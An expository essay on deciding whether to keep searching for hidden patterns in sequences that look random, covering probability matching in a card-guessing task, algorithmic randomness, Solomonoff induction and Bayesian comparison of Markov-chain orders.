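# When to keep searching for patterns in an environment believed to be random

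## The choice between searching for a pattern and playing the odds

When events look random, an agent (any person, animal or program that makes predictions or takes actions) has to decide how to respond to the errors it keeps making. It can keep testing hypotheses about hidden structure, or it can treat its errors as noise and play the odds, which means backing the most likely outcome every time. Hidden structure, also called a pattern, is any dependence of outcomes on past outcomes, on the context or on the agent's own actions that would improve the agent's predictions if it knew about it.

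Psychologists have studied this choice since the early 1950s, mostly by asking people to guess which colour or light will come next. Statisticians face a version of it when they choose between a simple model and an elaborate one, and computer scientists face it when they write programs that learn by trial and error.

### The card task

A card-guessing game illustrates most of the problem. A player predicts the colour of each card before an experimenter turns it over. Each card has a 70% chance of being blue and a 30% chance of being red, regardless of the earlier cards. A correct prediction earns a nickel and a wrong one earns nothing. *Lawful Uncertainty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes the game from a book on rational choice by the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

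A player who wants as many nickels as possible should say blue every time. Psychologists use the term maximizing for always choosing the option most likely to pay. Here it is right on 70% of the cards. People in experiments often do something closer to probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it pays. A matcher says blue on 70% of the cards and is right on 70% of those, which yields 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The matcher says red on the other 30% and is right on 30% of those, which adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a total of 58%. Over a thousand cards, the maximizer expects $35 and the matcher $29.

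Maximizing beats matching in any deck that has some red cards but more blue ones. If a share p of the cards is blue, maximizing is right with probability p and matching with probability p² + (1 − p)² (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017, *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*). The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at p = 0.75, where matching is right 12.5 percentage points less often. The 70% deck is close to this worst case, with a difference of 12 points.

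Matching fails because it guesses the right number of reds, but nothing in the earlier cards shows where they will fall. Each red guess therefore swaps a 70% chance of a nickel for a 30% chance, which loses two cents on average. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, treat this as a breach of stochastic dominance, the principle that when two bets offer the same prize, one should take the bet with the better chance of winning.

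A player can guess 58% of cards correctly without trying to match the colours' frequencies. Someone who always names the colour of the previous card will say blue about 70% of the time, and Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that this habit produces exact probability matching. Yudkowsky suspects that the all-blue strategy never occurs to many players. People expect a good set of predictions to look like the thing it predicts, and an unbroken run of blue guesses doesn't look like the mix of colours in the cards.

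### What the player does not know

This arithmetic assumed independent draws, but a player usually can't be sure of this. According to Koehler and James, a player might wonder whether one colour comes up more often, whether the order follows a predictable pattern, whether the odds change during the game, and whether their own guesses affect what comes next. A player can usually tell from a few dozen cards that blue is more common. The other questions take much longer to answer, and no number of cards can rule out every possible pattern.

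People maximize more often when the experimenter tells them that the draws are independent, but it is still reasonable to doubt this. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) notes that sequences of independent random draws are rare in life, as are settings where the odds stay fixed. Even the coin toss, the usual model of pure chance, has some structure. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) established this tendency from 350,757 flips, far more than anyone would make before judging a coin fair.

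The reward for finding a pattern can be large. Suppose the experimenter has arranged the deck in a fixed, repeating order of seven blues and three reds. Blue still makes up 70% of the cards, but a player who learns the order can guess every card correctly and earn another $15 over a thousand cards.

Patterns in the order of the cards are usually described as Markov chains. A sequence is a Markov chain of order k when the chance of the next outcome depends only on the previous k outcomes. Independent draws have order 0. If a household alternates between putting out recycling and rubbish each week, the sequence has order 1, because last week's bin determines this week's. A deck that repeats blue, blue, red has order 2. If the last card was blue, the next could be either colour, but the last two cards determine it.

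The dependence can also be loose. In a streaky deck, for example, a red card might follow a red card 80% of the time and a blue card follow a blue card about 91% of the time. In the long run this deck is also 70% blue, so counting colours alone would not distinguish it from the independent deck. But a player who always names the colour of the previous card will be right 88% of the time (0.7 × 0.914 + 0.3 × 0.8), compared with 58% on independent cards.

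| Strategy | Independent cards | Streaky cards |
|---|---|---|
| Always say blue | 70% | 70% |
| Name the colour of the previous card | 58% | 88% |

The table shows two mistakes the player can make. One is to search for a pattern when the cards are independent. Every hypothesis the player bets on then lowers the score below 70%, and even one that costs no money takes up attention. The other is to give up the search when the deck is streaky, because a player who always predicts blue gets 18 fewer predictions right in every hundred cards than one who uses the streaks.

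Giving up too early is harder to notice than searching for too long. A player who searches in vain sees the losses pile up and can stop at any time. A player who has settled on blue scores the expected 70% on either deck, and can't tell from the score alone that a better one was possible. The player could learn that only from the record of which card followed which, but has no reason to check it after giving up the search.

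### Noise and ignorance

Whether a search can succeed depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Further observation or thought would remove ignorance, but irreducible noise remains however much the agent observes and computes. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American in 2024, illustrates the difference with a coin. Before he flips it, most people put the chance of heads at one half. After he flips it, peeks and covers it up, most still say one half, a little grudgingly. The outcome is now settled, so their uncertainty is only ignorance, which he could end by lifting his hand.

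Researchers who work on prediction call noise aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Which of the two an agent faces depends on what it knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin before it lands. Somebody who knew its full physical state could beat even odds, so what counts as noise in one model of the toss is missing knowledge in another. More generally, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that noise is irreducible within a chosen way of modelling the problem, but some of it may turn out to be structure in a richer model that tracks more of the hidden detail.

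The card task has the same ambiguity. If the experimenter shuffled the whole stack beforehand, the colour of the next card is already fixed, like the coin under the hand. But the player isn't allowed to look, and if the shuffle was thorough, studying the earlier cards won't help. The uncertainty is therefore noise for the player, but not for an accomplice who saw the experimenter prepare the stack.

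### What the player gets to see

Agents also differ in how much they learn from each attempt. Under full feedback, an agent sees what every option would have paid, while under partial feedback it sees only the result of the option it chose. Investing in its simplest form gives full feedback, because someone who buys one stock in the morning can look up in the evening how all the others did. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives medical treatment as a classic example of partial feedback, because the doctor sees how the patient fares on the drug given but never learns how the same patient would have fared on another.

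Sources use different names for feedback in which the agent sees only the result of its own choice. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it "bandit feedback", after the gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits. He uses "partial feedback" for cases between this and seeing the result of every option, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that any lower price would have sold as well. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses "partial feedback" for the slot-machine case, and this section follows his usage.

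Partial feedback forces a choice between exploring and exploiting. Exploring means trying an option to learn about it, and exploiting means taking the option that looks best given what is already known. A diner who goes back to a favourite restaurant is exploiting, while one who tries a new place is exploring, at the risk of a bad dinner. The two conflict because a diner who always returns to the favourite will never find out whether the new place is better.

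The card task gives full feedback because every card turns face up whatever the player guessed. The feedback would still be full if the experimenter hid the cards and only handed over the nickels, since with two colours a missing nickel after a guess of blue means the card was red. Feher da Silva and colleagues conclude that a player can find the better colour without ever betting on the worse one, so exploring in the sense of the restaurant example is unnecessary. The player would need to explore if there were two decks and he or she could see a card only from the deck chosen.

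### Three quantities

The decision to go on searching turns on how probable a pattern is, what it would be worth and what testing for it costs.

The prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the neighbours are away, then notices that their curtains are closed. The neighbours always close the curtains when they travel, and close them on 30% of days when they are at home. The probability that they are away with the curtains closed is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and the probability that they are at home with the curtains closed is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The posterior probability that they are away is therefore 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or about 27%. A card player updates their belief in streaks in the same way as they see more cards, starting from a prior that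 depends on what they think of experimenters.

The value of a pattern depends on how much it would improve the predictions and how many predictions are left. On the streaky deck, knowing about the streaks adds 18 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.9 cents per card, which comes to $9 over a thousand cards. A player who gives streaks a prior of 10% should value the chance of finding them at no more than 90 cents, even assuming the search would succeed immediately. With a hundred cards left, the limit is nine cents.

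That gain has to be weighed against the cost of searching. If the player tests hunches by betting on them, each red guess on an independent deck loses two cents on average, so 45 such guesses use up the 90 cents. With a hundred cards left, the total loss exceeds what the pattern could return by the fifth guess. In the card task, the player can avoid this loss by watching for streaks while saying blue. But attention is limited, and longer patterns need more of it. To check whether the next card depends on the previous k cards, the player has to keep a separate tally for each of the 2ᵏ possible runs of k colours. For k = 1, that means two tallies. For k = 14, Feher da Silva and colleagues calculate that it means 16,384, and they conclude that a player would need tens of thousands of cards to learn a pattern of that length.

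## What it means for a sequence to be random to an agent

A player who has searched a few hundred cards for a pattern and found none will probably conclude that the cards are random. This can mean that a physical process governed by chance produced the cards, that the sequence has no description much shorter than itself, or that it passes some set of statistical tests. It can also mean only that this player, with the hypotheses they can think of and the computing they can do, cannot predict the cards better than chance.

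Everyday speech mixes up these four claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* calls the idea that being random amounts to happening by chance the Commonplace Thesis. Often some of the four claims are true while others are false, and the decision to stop searching depends on what the player can predict.

### Chance

Chance describes a process, and a chance process can produce an orderly sequence. A fair coin flipped twenty times lands heads every time about once in a million attempts. The philosopher Thomas Icard writes in Stanford Magazine that there may also be ways to get a disorderly sequence without chance.

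Physical chance doesn't determine whether searching for patterns is worthwhile, either. Chance affects every card in the streaky deck, just as it does in the independent one, but learning about the streaks is still useful.

### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A plain list of 1,000 blue and red cards, with 1 for blue and 0 for red, takes 1,000 bits. If the cards repeat a pattern of seven blues and three reds, a one-line program can print the whole list. A typical sequence of streaky cards needs about 512 bits, because a program can use its shortest codes for cards that continue a streak. A typical sequence of independent cards needs about 881 bits, which is less than 1,000 only because blue is more common than red. In this sense, a sequence is random relative to given odds when no program describes it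 in appreciably fewer bits than those odds imply.

Most sequences have no short description. A fair coin flipped n times can produce 2ⁿ equally likely sequences, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than the list of flips. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can therefore be described by a program that short.

A sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, depends on the programming language. Sterkenburg (2026, *Solomonoff Induction*) explains that switching from one language to another changes the complexity of any sequence by no more than a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a very long sequence, but it can exceed the complexity of a sequence of twenty cards.

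No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Somebody could add a few lines that go through all sequences in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The enlarged program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, but it would print a sequence that no program under a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

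A searcher can still find an upper limit on the complexity of the cards, since it is no greater than the length of any program that prints them. To show that no shorter program prints them, the searcher would have to know what every shorter program eventually prints, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a limit above which one cannot prove the complexity of any particular sequence. *Randomness?* (2019) applies this to measurements on quantum systems, the usual candidates for real physical chance. Even if the results are random, one can be "only almost sure" of it.

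### Passing tests

A statistical test picks out results that would be rare if the assumed odds were right. For example, if each of a thousand cards independently has a 70% chance of being blue, the number of blues falls between 672 and 728 about 95% of the time, so a count of 800 would be strong evidence against those odds.

In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random if it passes every test that a computer could carry out. Each test is a series of shrinking sets of sequences, with probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. One test of the 70% deck uses the sequences that open with two blues, then four, then six, which have probabilities of 0.49, 0.24 and 0.12. A sequence fails if it lies in every set, as an endless run of blue does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* calls a sequence that fails "significant",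 in the statistician's sense. Independent draws pass all the tests with probability 1.

This definition applies to infinite sequences, but a player sees only the beginning of one. Any finite run of cards could be followed by independent draws, in which case the whole sequence may be random, or by blue forever, in which case it isn't. A player can show that a pattern is useful by predicting new cards with it, but no comparable test could show that there is no pattern. An agent that believes a sequence is random can therefore only mean that this is highly probable.

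Practical test batteries also contain a limited number of tests. They check properties such as whether each symbol is as common as it should be and whether runs have the right lengths, and they miss patterns their designers did not think of. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, lists the whole numbers in order. Every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits, yet its digits are easy to predict. *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) accordingly treats equal frequencies as only a symptom of randomness.

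A card deck can have the same defect. Suppose the experimenter deals from a pseudorandom generator, a program that uses a fixed rule to turn a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. This generator stores a number from 0 to 99. For each card, it multiplies the stored number by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits as the new number. The card is blue if the new number is below 70 and red otherwise. From a seed of 0, the generator produces 7, 54, 41, 68, 35, 42, 89 and 76, so it deals six blue cards and two red ones.

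The generator goes through all hundred numbers before it repeats, so exactly 70 cards in every hundred are blue. A player who looks for streaks learns almost nothing, because red follows red 33% of the time and blue follows blue 71% of the time, compared with 30% and 70% for independent cards. But someone who knew the rule could try all hundred seeds, rule out those that give a wrong colour, and usually know every later card after seeing a few dozen.

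### Pi, hidden seeds and secret messages

The digits of pi would also make a good deck if the experimenter dealt blue for 0 to 6 and red for 7 to 9. *Can π generate itself?* (2026) used the 314 trillion known digits in place of random numbers to estimate pi. It treated the digits as coordinates of points scattered over a square, then multiplied the share of points that landed inside a quarter circle by four. The estimate works well, although as of August 2026 nobody had proved that every string of digits occurs in pi as often as it would in random digits.

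The digits of pi are not produced by chance, and they are not random by Martin-Löf's definition either, because a short program can print them. A reader can still mistake them for random digits. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) shows a stretch that "looks really random" before identifying it as the digits of pi that follow the first million. A player given the pi deck could get every card right by thinking of pi and finding the right place in its digits.

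A player who guesses the rule behind a cryptographic pseudorandom generator still needs the seed to predict the sequence. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. The sequence has a short description, consisting of the rule and the seed, but no player can find it by trial. Cryptographers design such generators so that no known shortcut does much better than trying every seed.

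An encrypted message also has a short description, made up of the cipher, the key and a compressed version of the original text. Without the key, the message looks like noise until someone finds a weakness in the cipher. In December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, describes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock when AI breakthroughs mature. These adversaries treat the apparent randomness of the text as a result of their own ignorance, which they may overcome later.

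| Sequence | Does chance produce it? | Is there a short description? | Does it pass the usual tests? | Can a player beat the odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Yes, for practical purposes | Almost certainly not | Nearly always | Barely, by knowing which side started up |
| Pi, from a hidden position | No | Yes | Yes, so far | Yes, after thinking of pi |
| Strong generator, hidden seed | Only the seed | Yes | Yes | Not by any known method |
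| Encrypted message, hidden key | Only the key | Yes | Yes, with a good cipher | Not unless the cipher has a weakness |

### Which claim the decision needs

Someone deciding whether to stop searching needs to know whether more searching could improve their predictions. That depends on what they can predict given their computing power and their hypothesis class, the set of possible structures they can consider. As the hidden seed example shows, a short description of the sequence is useless to a player who can't find it. Chance can also produce many patterns that a player could find, as it did in the streaky deck. Test results help to the extent that the tests cover patterns the player could bet on.

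One objection is that this lets too many sequences count as random. An agent that tried one hypothesis and gave up would find almost everything unpredictable, and could attribute this to the world rather than to its own lack of effort. The claim that a sequence is random to an agent must therefore cover what the agent could predict after all the observation and thought it still has the resources for. The agent's set of hypotheses can also grow, since a player can read about pseudorandom generators or ask a friend for ideas.

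The other three claims are useful as evidence. A player who watches the experimenter shuffle thoroughly by hand has good reason to think no search will succeed. If a laptop deals the cards, a short rule almost certainly exists, and the player has to judge whether anybody could find it.

### Can an ideal predictor accept that it cannot predict?

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Lawful Uncertainty* wondered what kind of ideal reasoner could come to believe that it cannot predict. The reader described an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program. If the cards are truly random, no program generates them, so all of the predictor's hypotheses seem to be wrong. It might keep trying one program after another and do worse than a person who always says blue.

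The standard model of such a predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. In the easiest version to follow, each hypothesis is a program that takes the cards so far and returns a probability for the next one. One very short program always gives blue a probability of 0.7. Other programs describe the streaky deck, the repeating deck and the pi deck. The puzzle comes from assuming that every program must name the next card with certainty.

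The predictor starts by giving every program a positive weight, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Shorter programs usually get more weight. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, argues for a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the hypothesis, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict a card, the predictor takes the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. After seeing the card, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the colour that came up, then rescales the weights. A program that was certain of blue has a weight of zero after the first red card.

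If the cards come from one of the distributions on the list, the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones with probability 1, by the convergence theorem. On the independent deck, its probability of blue therefore approaches 70%, and it bets blue.

Hutter's version also limits the predictor's total expected error. The error on each card is the sum, over the two colours, of the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total over the whole game, however long, is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight the true distribution had at the start. The predictor says red only when it puts blue at 50% or lower, which is at least 20 points too low. Each red guess therefore adds at least 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the total, so the expected number of red guesses is at most ln(1/w) / 0.08, or 12.5 × ln(1/w).

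If the 70% hypothesis started with a weight of one in ten, the predictor will guess red at most 29 times on average, even in an endless game. With a starting weight of one in a million, the limit is 173. At two cents each, 173 red guesses cost about $3.50 in total, whereas a probability matcher loses $6 on every thousand cards.

The same predictor also finds patterns where they exist. When a fixed rule determines every card, Hutter shows that the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the weight it initially gave that rule. If the deck that repeats seven blues and three reds started with a weight of one in a thousand, the predictor would guess wrong at most nine times in total.

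The answer to the puzzle stays the same even if every program must predict each card with certainty. After a thousand cards, many of the programs that fit the whole record consist of a decoder for 70/30 odds and a long string of bits that it turns into those cards. Continuing with blue takes about 0.5 more bits and continuing with red about 1.7, so the programs that predict blue next are shorter and hold about 70% of the weight. Sterkenburg describes the general result that feeding random bits to a universal computer gives the same family of predictors as averaging over a slightly broader class of distributions.

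The ideal predictor can accept that it cannot predict the cards, in that it comes to give blue a 70% probability and bets accordingly. But it never becomes certain that there is no pattern. It keeps some weight on every program the cards have not contradicted, so it would pick up a rule if the deck began to follow one. It can keep all these hypotheses because it has unlimited computing power.

### Why no real agent can run it

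The theorem assumes that a computable distribution generates the cards and that the predictor's guesses do not affect them. If an experimenter could work out the predictor's probabilities and always turned up the colour it thought less likely, the predictor would lose every bet, while a player who always bet on whichever colour turned out more common would win at least half. The nickel bets pay only for correct guesses. On a scoring rule that rewards well-judged probabilities, the predictor would still do nearly as well as any computable rival, because Sterkenburg's bound for that rule holds on every sequence.

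Convergence with probability 1 also allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) prove in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that some universal predictors fail to converge on certain Martin-Löf random sequences. These failures have probability zero, so a card player can ignore them. The choice of programming language matters more in practice because it sets the predictor's starting weights, and versions based on different languages can disagree widely after a few dozen cards.

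The greatest obstacle is that nobody can build a predictor that learns every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence that the method never learns, by choosing at each step a colour to which the method gives a probability of 50% or less.

A programmer can approximate the ideal by limiting the number of programs and the time each may run. Sterkenburg points out that every such approximation loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and he recommends asking which assumptions suit the data. A player who considers only Markov chains up to order 3 can become almost certain that none of them beats always saying blue, and still miss the pattern in a deck dealt from the digits of pi.

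## How evidence should shift belief between noise and structure

A player who considers only independent draws and a few low-order Markov chains can compare them exactly with Bayesian model comparison. For each hypothesis, the player calculates how probable it made the observed cards and multiplies that by how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. A flexible hypothesis can fit almost any deck, so fitting this one counts less in its favor.

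### Model evidence

Suppose the first ten cards contain seven blues and three reds. If the draws are independent and each has a 70% chance of being blue, the probability of those ten cards in the order they appeared is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1 in 450. But a player who doesn't know the share of blue can't assume it is 70%. The hypothesis that the draws are independent allows any share from 0 to 1, and most of those shares make these ten cards less likely. The model evidence for a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its unknown parameters, which here means the share of blue.

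To take an average, the player needs a prior over the possible shares. The simplest prior treats all of them as equally likely. For a blue cards and b red ones, the average is then

evidence = a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

For seven blues and three reds this comes to 1 in 1,320, so not knowing the share lowers the evidence for the hypothesis by a factor of about three. The formula is a case of the Beta-binomial, which also covers priors that favour some shares over others. A Beta prior with settings α and β acts roughly like having seen some cards before the game, and the evidence becomes B(a + α, b + β) / B(α, β), where B(x, y) = (x − 1)! (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)! for whole numbers. Setting α and β to 1 gives the formula above.

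Forecasting one card at a time gives the same number. After a blues and b reds, the player gives the next card a chance of (a + 1) / (a + b + 2) of being blue, which is 50% for the first card. Multiplying together the probabilities of the colours that came up gives a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!. Model evidence therefore measures how well a hypothesis forecasts each card from the earlier ones. A hypothesis with many unknown parameters makes poor forecasts for longer, because estimating them takes more cards.

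For a Markov chain of order k, the player keeps one tally for each of the 2ᵏ possible runs of k cards, applies the formula to each tally, and multiplies the results. Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler derive this product in *Inferring Markov Chains* for chains of any order and any number of symbols.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds.

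### A worked example with mild streaks

In a deck with milder streaks than the streaky deck described earlier, a blue card follows a blue one 80% of the time and follows a red one 7/15 of the time, or about 47%. In the long run 70% of the cards are still blue, because at that share the deck changes from blue to red as often as it changes back (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.3 × 7/15 = 0.14).

In a typical run of 100 cards, 70 follow a blue card, and 56 of those are blue. The other 30 follow a red card, and 14 of those are blue. The evidence for independent draws is 70! × 30! / 101!, or about 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸. The evidence for order 1 is (56! × 14! / 71!) × (14! × 16! / 31!), or about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶. Both are tiny because any particular sequence of 100 cards is improbable, but their ratio, the Bayes factor, is 48 in favour of order 1.

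If the player initially put the odds of streaks at 1 to 100, the odds are now 48 to 100, a probability of 32%. The table repeats the calculation for other lengths, using typical counts for each.

| Cards | Bayes factor for order 1 | Probability of order 1, from prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 100 | 48 | 32% |
| 150 | 570 | 85% |
| 200 | 7,100 | 99% |

### What each card adds and each parameter costs

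The growth in the table comes from small contributions by individual cards. If the player knew the exact chances under both hypotheses, a blue card after a blue one would multiply the odds of streaks by 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14. A red card after a red one would multiply them by 1.78, and a change of colour in either direction would multiply them by 0.67.

Statisticians often measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, because adding is easier than multiplying. The three cases are worth +0.19, +0.83 and −0.58 bits and make up 56%, 16% and 28% of the cards, so the average card adds about 0.077 bits. A player who recorded the deck with a code that uses the streaks would save the same number of bits per card, since independent cards need 0.881 bits each and these need 0.804. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove in *Testing exchangeability* (2021) that the evidence gathered by their test for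 order-1 chains grows at exactly this rate in the long run.

The player doesn't know the chances, though, and after n cards can estimate each one only to within roughly 1/√n. Only about that fraction of the values allowed by the prior still fits the data, so averaging over all the allowed values dilutes the evidence by a factor of about √n, or ½ log₂ n bits, for each chance. This gives the rule of thumb known as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Independent draws of two colours have one parameter and an order-k chain has 2ᵏ, so BIC penalises the chain for 2ᵏ − 1 extra parameters.

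With prior odds of 1 to 100, the player needs 6.6 bits of evidence to overcome the prior and, at about 130 cards, another 3.5 to offset the penalty for one extra parameter. At 0.077 bits per card, collecting the total of 10.2 bits takes about 130 cards. The exact formula reaches even odds slightly sooner, at about 115 cards, because the rule of thumb leaves out a constant, 1.25 bits here.

The number of cards needed depends heavily on the strength of the pattern. In the original streaky deck, where red follows red 80% of the time, each card adds 0.37 bits, and about 24 cards are enough. For a coin that repeats its last result 51% of the time, the same calculation gives about 50,000 flips.

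The strength of the evidence also depends on luck. After 130 cards from the mildly streaky deck, the total for known chances averages 10 bits, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 bits, so roughly one player in six would have less than 4.5 bits and would still think the cards were probably independent.

### Why the penalty is necessary

Without a penalty, the player would always choose the longest memory. A chain of order 3 can copy any chain of order 1 by ignoring the two older cards, so its best fit is never appreciably worse and is almost always better. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) found that higher orders still had a better raw fit when the paths were randomly generated.

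The penalty grows quickly with the order. Over a thousand cards, each extra parameter adds about 5 bits, so the penalty is 5 bits for order 1, 35 for order 3 and 154 for order 5. But if a pattern is real, the improvement in fit is proportional to the number of cards, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, use this to explain why the right order eventually scores best, whether it is simple or complex.

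The rule of thumb can penalise a strict pattern too heavily. The deck that repeats seven blues and three reds has order 7, and therefore 128 possible contexts, but only ten of them ever occur. In the exact formula, a context that never occurs contributes a factor of 1, so it adds no penalty. After 37 cards, seven to fill the first context and 30 to predict, the exact Bayes factor is about 400 in favour of order 7. The rule of thumb would subtract more than 300 bits for the unused parameters, which would lead us to reject the pattern.

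The exact formula has a different weakness, which is that it can favor very long memories even when the flips are random. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 50 times in 100 flips, and one of the hypotheses has order 20. Almost no run of 20 flips occurs twice, so there is almost no data for estimating this hypothesis's probabilities, and it gives nearly every flip a probability of one half, which is correct for a fair coin. Under the order-0 hypothesis, the coin's bias has to be estimated from the flips, and the resulting evidence is eight times lower. A player who picked the order with the highest evidence would wrongly conclude that each flip depends on the previous 20.

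*Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) describes how evidence-based estimates of the Markov order can fail on independent draws, even as the number of draws n grows, unless the player caps the candidate orders at a limit that grows more slowly than log n. The BIC finds the true order without a cap. *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* (2009) proves that a much smaller penalty than the BIC's, which grows only as log log n, also works if the player caps the order at about log n.

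### Why randomness is hard to recognise

Evidence for a pattern accumulates much faster than evidence for noise. If 100 cards come out exactly as independence predicts, with blue following each colour 70% of the time, the Bayes factor favours independent draws by only about 4 to 1. After 1,000 such cards it is about 13 to 1, and after 10,000 about 40 to 1. In contrast, 200 cards from the mildly streaky deck gave odds of 7,100 to 1 against independence.

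This happens because independent draws are a special case of an order-1 chain, where blue is equally likely after either colour. Statisticians call such hypotheses nested. Cards that fit independence perfectly also fit a chain with very slight streaks, so no amount of data can completely separate the two. The player's only evidence for independence comes from the penalty on the chain's extra parameter, which grows slowly as more cards are drawn.

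Williams and Griffiths, in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, argue that people make some of their mistakes about chance because evidence for randomness tends to be weaker than evidence for structure. They compare a fair coin with one whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Five heads in ten flips favours the fair coin by only 2.7 to 1, while ten heads favours the other coin by 93 to 1. Even someone who reasoned perfectly would therefore often be unsure whether a fair coin was fair.

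One experiment tested whether people misjudge randomness because the evidence is weak or because their idea of randomness is confused. It gave 120 students sequences of 40 coin flips. One group judged whether each coin was fair or biased, and another judged whether it came up heads 70% or 30% of the time. The second group was much more accurate. A third group had the same task as the second, but saw sequences chosen to give evidence as weak as the first group's. This group did about as badly as the first, although its task didn't require judging randomness.

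In a second experiment, people were less accurate when one hypothesis was nested in the other, but whether one of the coins was fair made no significant difference. A third experiment tested how people judge streaks and alternation. The researchers told participants in the main condition only that some sequences were random and others were not, and adjusted their model for people's known tendency to find alternating sequences more random than they are. The share of people who called a sequence non-random still had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's probability that it was. People's misconceptions about randomness therefore add to a difficulty that would exist without them.

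In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues use the same comparison to define a sequence's randomness as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under a random process to its probability under a regular one. If "regular" covers everything a computer program can produce, this measure is approximately the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity minus its length. To model people's judgments, they restrict "regular" to patterns such as repetition, alternation and symmetry.

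This restricted model fits earlier experiments well. In one, people rated sequences of 21 flips as most random when they had about 14 changes between heads and tails, although a fair coin averages about 10. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with these ratings. In another experiment, people sorted sequences of eight flips into random and non-random. When the evidence was given its correct weight, the best-fitting model implied that they began by treating regular sources as about five times as likely as random ones, although half of the sequences were random.

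A player can get stronger evidence for noise by considering only strong patterns as alternatives, as Williams and Griffiths suggest. If the only alternative is the original streaky deck, with its exact chances, each independent card adds about 0.44 bits of evidence against it on average. The player can then reach odds of 100 to 1 against that deck in about 15 cards. This result applies only to that deck, so milder streaks remain untested.

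### Trying many patterns

The calculations so far assumed that the player had one pattern in mind. A player who keeps thinking of new ones will eventually find one that fits by chance. If a deck has no pattern, 100 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce five false alarms on average, and at least one 99% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each test here would have to meet a 0.05% threshold.

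A Bayesian player instead divides the prior among the candidate patterns. Suppose the player thinks there is a 50% chance that the deck has some pattern and considers 1,000 candidates equally plausible. Each candidate then has a prior of 0.05%. If the draws favor one of them over independence by a Bayes factor of 200, the odds of that pattern relative to independent draws are still only 1 to 5. A player who ignored the other 999 candidates and started from even odds would put them at 200 to 1.

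Dividing the prior among the candidate patterns accounts for how often chance alone produces strong evidence for one of them. If the draws are independent and the player's prior over the share of blue is right, the Bayes factor for any alternative averages 1. The chance that it reaches 200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, so among 1,000 candidates, up to five on average will reach 200 by chance.

The shares don't have to be equal. Ramdas and colleagues give order k a weight of 6 / (π²k²), or 61% for order 1, 15% for order 2 and 7% for order 3. These weights add up to 1 over infinitely many orders, so the player doesn't have to choose a maximum order in advance. Order 3 loses about 4 bits because of its weight, which is small compared with the 35 bits it loses by having to estimate its parameters over a thousand cards.

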